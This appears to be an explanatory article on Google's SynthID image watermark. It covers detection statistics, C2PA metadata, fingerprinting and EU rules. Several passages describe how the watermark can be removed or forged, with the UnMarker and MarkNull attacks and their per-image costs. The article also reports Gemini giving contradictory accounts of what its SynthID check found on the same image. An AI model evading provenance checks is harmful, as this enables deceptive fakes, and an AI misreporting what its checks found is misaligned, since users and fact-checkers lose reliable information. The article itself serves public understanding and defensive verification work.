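$$d\big(x,f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon,\qquad g\big(f(x)\big)=+1,\qquad g(x)=-1.$$

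A marked image looks the same as its original, but the decoder flags only the marked one. An invisible change can therefore always make the decoder pass a marked image as unmarked, because restoring the original would do so. Forgery is possible for the same reason, since every unmarked photograph has a nearly identical copy that the decoder would flag. Training can't rule out either attack without making the mark visible or detection unreliable. It can only make the change hard to find for someone who lacks the original or the encoder.

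Regeneration is one way to try to remove a watermark. In theory, enough added noise will drown out any faint watermark, and a clean image model can then restore the picture. Kassis and Hengartner note that this guarantee covers only watermarks that leave the picture's content unchanged, and that it depends on adding enough noise. A stronger watermark needs more noise, and the restored picture may then no longer look like the original.

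Cao and colleagues offer a related proof that rebuilding a picture with a model discards most of a faint watermark. The proof assumes that the watermark mostly pushes the picture slightly outside the range of images that a model would naturally produce. Their own results give some reason to doubt this assumption for SynthID, since the simplest attack relies on a similar kind of filtering and did not reduce Gemini's detection of the watermark.

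Even if the watermark can always be removed, making removal expensive can help. Kassis and Hengartner report that UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image on a machine that rents for $32.77 an hour. That is up to about $2.70 per image, or $2.7 million for a million images. This might deter someone who wants to flood a social network with fakes, but not someone who wants to spread a single damaging one.

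The faster version of MarkNull, however, takes half a second per image, which would cut the cost of attacking a million images to about $4,600 at the same hourly price. If the result on 20 images holds more widely, this would undermine DeepMind's aim of making attacks too expensive at scale. Attackers would still need the skill to set up such an attack, and Google's next decoder might detect the watermark despite the attack. Most people who share AI-generated images will presumably never try to remove the watermark, so it can still identify theirs.

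## What can a detection tool tell you, and how does the watermark work with C2PA?

A SynthID check can show that an AI tool from one of a few companies probably made or edited a picture. It can't show whether the scene in the picture is real, and a picture without the watermark may still have come from AI. C2PA metadata can add detail, such as which program made the picture and what edits followed, but only while it stays attached to the file.

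### Who can check an image

Google widened access to detection in stages. In 2023, customers in the Vertex AI beta could check images as well as mark them. In May 2025, Google announced the SynthID Detector, a separate website for journalists, media professionals and researchers. From November 2025, people could upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google later added the same check to Search and Chrome. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, put the combined requests for this check in Gemini, Search and Chrome at more than a million a day.

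On 7 October 2026, Google opened the SynthID Detector site to everyone, though only in English. Users have to log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and Google told Simons there was no other way to access the site.

The tools don't all read the same companies' watermarks:

| Tool | Whose SynthID images it recognises | Does it also check C2PA metadata? |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector site | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | No |
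| Gemini app | Google | Yes |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Yes |

A ChatGPT picture can therefore carry a SynthID watermark and still get a negative answer from Gemini. Some press guides add to the confusion. Before the October opening, EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, wrote that SynthID works only on items made with Google's AI. That is still right for Gemini, but the public site also covers the partner companies listed in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

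### From a score to an answer

The decoder gives each image a score, which the detector uses to decide whether the image is watermarked. The payload bits that a real decoder reads from an unmarked image usually don't behave like fair coin tosses. Developers often assume they do when calculating how unlikely a given number of matches would be, so the calculated false positive rate can be wrong. Gowal and colleagues prefer conformal p-values, which are calculated by comparing the new image's score with the scores of images whose status is already known.

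The operator first collects $n$ unwatermarked images, called a calibration set, and runs the decoder on each. For a new image $x$ with score $s(x)$, the p-value for the hypothesis "this image is not watermarked" is

$$p_0(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration images that score at least as high as the new one. Suppose the set has 9,999 images and 4 of them score that high. Then $p_0=(1+4)/10{,}000=0.0005$. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% rejects "not watermarked" whenever $p_0$ is 0.001 or less, so this image counts as watermarked.

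The guarantee holds because a new unwatermarked image that resembles the calibration images is equally likely to land in any of the 10,000 places when all the scores are ranked. The operator would wrongly flag it only if it landed in the top ten, which has a 0.1% chance of happening.

A second p-value, $p_1$, tests the opposite hypothesis, that the image is watermarked. It uses a calibration set of watermarked images and counts those that score no higher than the new one. A very small $p_1$ means that the score is too low for a watermarked image. With 9,999 images in each set and the same cutoff of 0.001 for both tests, three new images might come out like this:

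| Image | Unwatermarked images scoring at least as high | $p_0$ | Watermarked images scoring no higher | $p_1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.0005 | 2,999 | 0.3000 | Watermarked |
| B | 6,199 | 0.6200 | 2 | 0.0003 | Not watermarked |
| C | 39 | 0.0040 | 24 | 0.0025 | No answer |

Image C's score is rather high for an unwatermarked image and rather low for a watermarked one, but not unusual enough to rule out either, so the detector abstains. Abstaining lets the operator limit both false alarms and misses, but it leaves some users without an answer.

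A very good decoder can give the detection tool a different reason to abstain. If the decoder separates watermarked and unwatermarked images so well that there is a gap between their scores, an image whose score falls in the gap fits neither group. Both p-values are then tiny, so the tool can't safely give either answer.

The size of the calibration set limits how strict the test can be. With 9,999 images, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000, so an operator who wanted at most one false alarm per million unwatermarked images would need at least 999,999. The guarantee also covers only images like those in the set. If the set is mostly photographs and users upload mostly memes and logos, the real false positive rate could be higher. Operators can add edited versions of the calibration images to make the test more realistic. In theory this doubles the guaranteed error rate, though Gowal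 and colleagues say they never observed this in practice. Operators can also change the calibration set without retraining either network, so they can respond quickly to a run of false alarms.

The detector can test the payload the same way. It calculates p-values for each bit and combines them to test whether a particular payload, say one assigned to OpenAI, fits the image. With a long payload and heavy editing, several candidates may pass. The detector can then leave the source unidentified, and the number of candidates that passed roughly indicates how heavily the image was edited.

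### How many hits are false

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when few images are watermarked. Suppose a detector checks a million images, of which 1% carry the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 unwatermarked images. If it also finds nearly all of the 10,000 watermarked ones, as SynthID-O did in DeepMind's tests, about 9% of the flagged images are false alarms.

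That share depends heavily on what people upload. If half of the million images were watermarked, only about 0.1% of the hits would be false. If one in a thousand were, there would be 999 false alarms and about 1,000 true hits, so about half the hits would be false. Fact-checkers who upload only suspicious pictures can therefore probably trust a hit much more than a social network that scans everything can.

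The 0.1% false alarm rate comes from DeepMind's benchmark. Google hasn't published the rate for its public tools, and that rate may be far lower. At 0.001%, the same million images would produce about ten false alarms.

### What a hit means

Google's sample result states that the file "was made or edited with Google AI" and may have changed since. That wording covers both a scene generated from a text prompt and a real photograph with a passer-by erased. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that, according to Google, the watermark can't distinguish between the two. The SynthID Detector may help a little, since Google has said it can highlight the parts of an image that carry the mark. But a watermark across the whole picture wouldn't prove that the event never happened, because someone might have used AI to sharpen a blurred photograph of it.

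A positive result is most useful when people pass off an AI picture as an ordinary photograph. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's watermark in a widely shared picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Two months later, a picture circulated of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cites a SynthID watermark as showing that OpenAI's tools generated the picture. The watermark alone would also fit a real photograph to which an OpenAI tool had added the scarf, though such a picture would still mislead people about what Mahmood wore.

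The five politicians' pictures that Full Fact (2026) investigated in October are harder to interpret. Even a sincere denial of AI use can be wrong, because someone can use an AI editing feature without realising it or receive a picture that somebody else edited. Google's decision to update the detector suggests that at least some of the hits were false alarms.

### When the chatbot gets it wrong

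Gemini adds another source of error because the user sees a chatbot's answer rather than the detector's output. Google says Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to respond.

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had already posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) describes three attempts to check the White House version with Gemini:

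1. Gemini reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture and in a cropped copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer.
2. A few hours later, Gemini called the White House picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. It did not mention SynthID.
3. Less than an hour after that, Gemini reported that SynthID had found the picture was not made with Google's AI.

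Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy. The second answer is probably not evidence about the watermark, since Gemini may not have run the check. The contradiction between the other two is more serious, because a fixed decoder with a fixed threshold should return the same result for the same file. The fault is most likely somewhere between the detector and the chatbot's reply, although Google could also have changed the detector in the meantime. Nobody outside Google could settle the question, because there was no public detector.

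Even so, the picture was almost certainly altered. Noem's version and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, both contradicted it, and the White House didn't dispute that it had been altered. Only the claim that Google's AI had altered it depended on SynthID.

Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a clear bug in Gemini. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) tested a real photo, a real video, an AI image and an AI video in four separate chats. In each chat, he uploaded a real file and then an AI one, or the reverse. Gemini always repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had rolled out a fix, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm it. The bug doesn't easily explain the Intercept case, where Gemini gave different answers about pictures uploaded together.

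The bug might affect the MarkNull removal tests, though, in which Gemini gave the same answer about all 20 pictures after each attack. If Cao and colleagues checked a whole batch in one chat while the bug was present, Gemini could have repeated a single result 20 times. The bug wouldn't have affected the results if they used a new chat for each picture.

### What a miss means

Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. The picture may be a real photograph, but there are several other possibilities:

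- It came from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Meta, for instance, has its own watermark, Content Seal.
- It came from an older model, before the company began adding the watermark. EBU gives this as a limit of OpenAI's checker.
- The user asked the wrong tool, for instance by checking a ChatGPT picture in Gemini.
- Editing or a deliberate attack weakened the signal too much. EBU saw Google's tool miss a photograph of a screen that was showing a Google AI image.

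Many tools report only that they found no watermark, which users can easily take to mean that a picture is real. But Gemini's third answer to The Intercept included the caveat that the check couldn't determine whether other companies' AI had been involved.

### What C2PA adds

A C2PA record is a signed history stored with the image file. The program that creates an image records what it did, such as generating the image with an AI model. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with C2PA software can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed the image without signing a new record, the hashes no longer match. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own signed entry and keep the earlier ones.

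The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. The bigger practical problem is that the record, like other metadata, is easily lost. A file that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one.

Unlike SynthID, C2PA can also support a claim that a photograph is real, because a camera can sign a picture as it takes it. However, if someone used a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a screen, the file could have a valid record of a camera capture and, as in EBU's test, no detectable watermark. The record would be accurate, but a viewer could easily conclude from it that the image wasn't AI-generated.

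### Fingerprint search

A company can also keep a database of fingerprints of the images it has generated. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers, calculated from the image, that should stay similar after ordinary edits. To check a picture later, the company calculates its fingerprint and searches the database for a close match. This method leaves the picture unchanged, so there is no mark to see or remove.

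The main weakness is false matches, which become more common as the database grows. Suppose an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any given stored fingerprint, and matches are independent. The chance of at least one false match is then about 1% with 10 billion stored fingerprints and about 16% with 180 billion. Storage also costs money, so Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time.

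| | SynthID watermark | C2PA metadata | Fingerprint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A short payload in the pixels | A detailed signed record with the file | A numerical summary in a company's database |
| Usual failure | Heavy edits or attacks hide or erase the signal | Software or a user strips the record | Unrelated images match, or the company has deleted the entry |
| Who can check | Anyone the operator gives access to a detector | Anyone with C2PA software | Whoever controls the database |

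Combining the methods can help because they fail in different ways. Requiring both a correct payload and a matching fingerprint would reduce accidental false alarms and forgeries. If the errors were independent, a 1% false-match rate would cut the 990 false alarms in the earlier example to about 10. But the detector would also reject genuine images whose fingerprints the company had deleted.

### Using the watermark to find a lost record

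A watermark can also help recover missing C2PA metadata. When a company generates an image, it can put an ID number in the watermark's payload and save a copy of the signed metadata in a database under that number. If a website later strips the metadata from the image, a checking tool can read the number from the pixels and retrieve the copy. In the C2PA standard, this link is a "soft binding" because it survives changes to the file that would make the hash no longer match.

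Numbering 180 billion images in sequence takes only 38 bits, so SynthID-O's payload could hold three copies of the number. The recovered record describes the image as the company saved it and doesn't include later edits. Ideally, the tool would show the user the original picture for comparison, which would also help expose a payload copied from another image.

Gowal and colleagues mention soft binding only in passing and don't describe SynthID-Image working this way. Google and OpenAI currently use a simpler method, attaching both signals and checking for each separately. When OpenAI's page or Gemini finds an intact C2PA record, the user can get details that the watermark doesn't hold. If only the watermark remains, the user still learns which company's tools were involved. The SynthID Detector site covers more companies but doesn't read the metadata, so a careful user might need to try more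 than one tool.

### Visible labels and EU law

In August 2026, Google added an option to leave the visible label off AI-generated images while keeping the SynthID watermark and C2PA data. People who see such an image get no warning unless the platform adds one or they check it themselves.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material are exempt. EBU describes the Act more broadly, as requiring labels on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give generators already on the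 market more time, so the deadline for older systems may be later than that.

People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them as artificial. The rules are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. SynthID and C2PA can help Google meet the marking duty without a visible label, but a newspaper or political party that publishes a deepfake can't rely on an invisible watermark as its disclosure to its audience.
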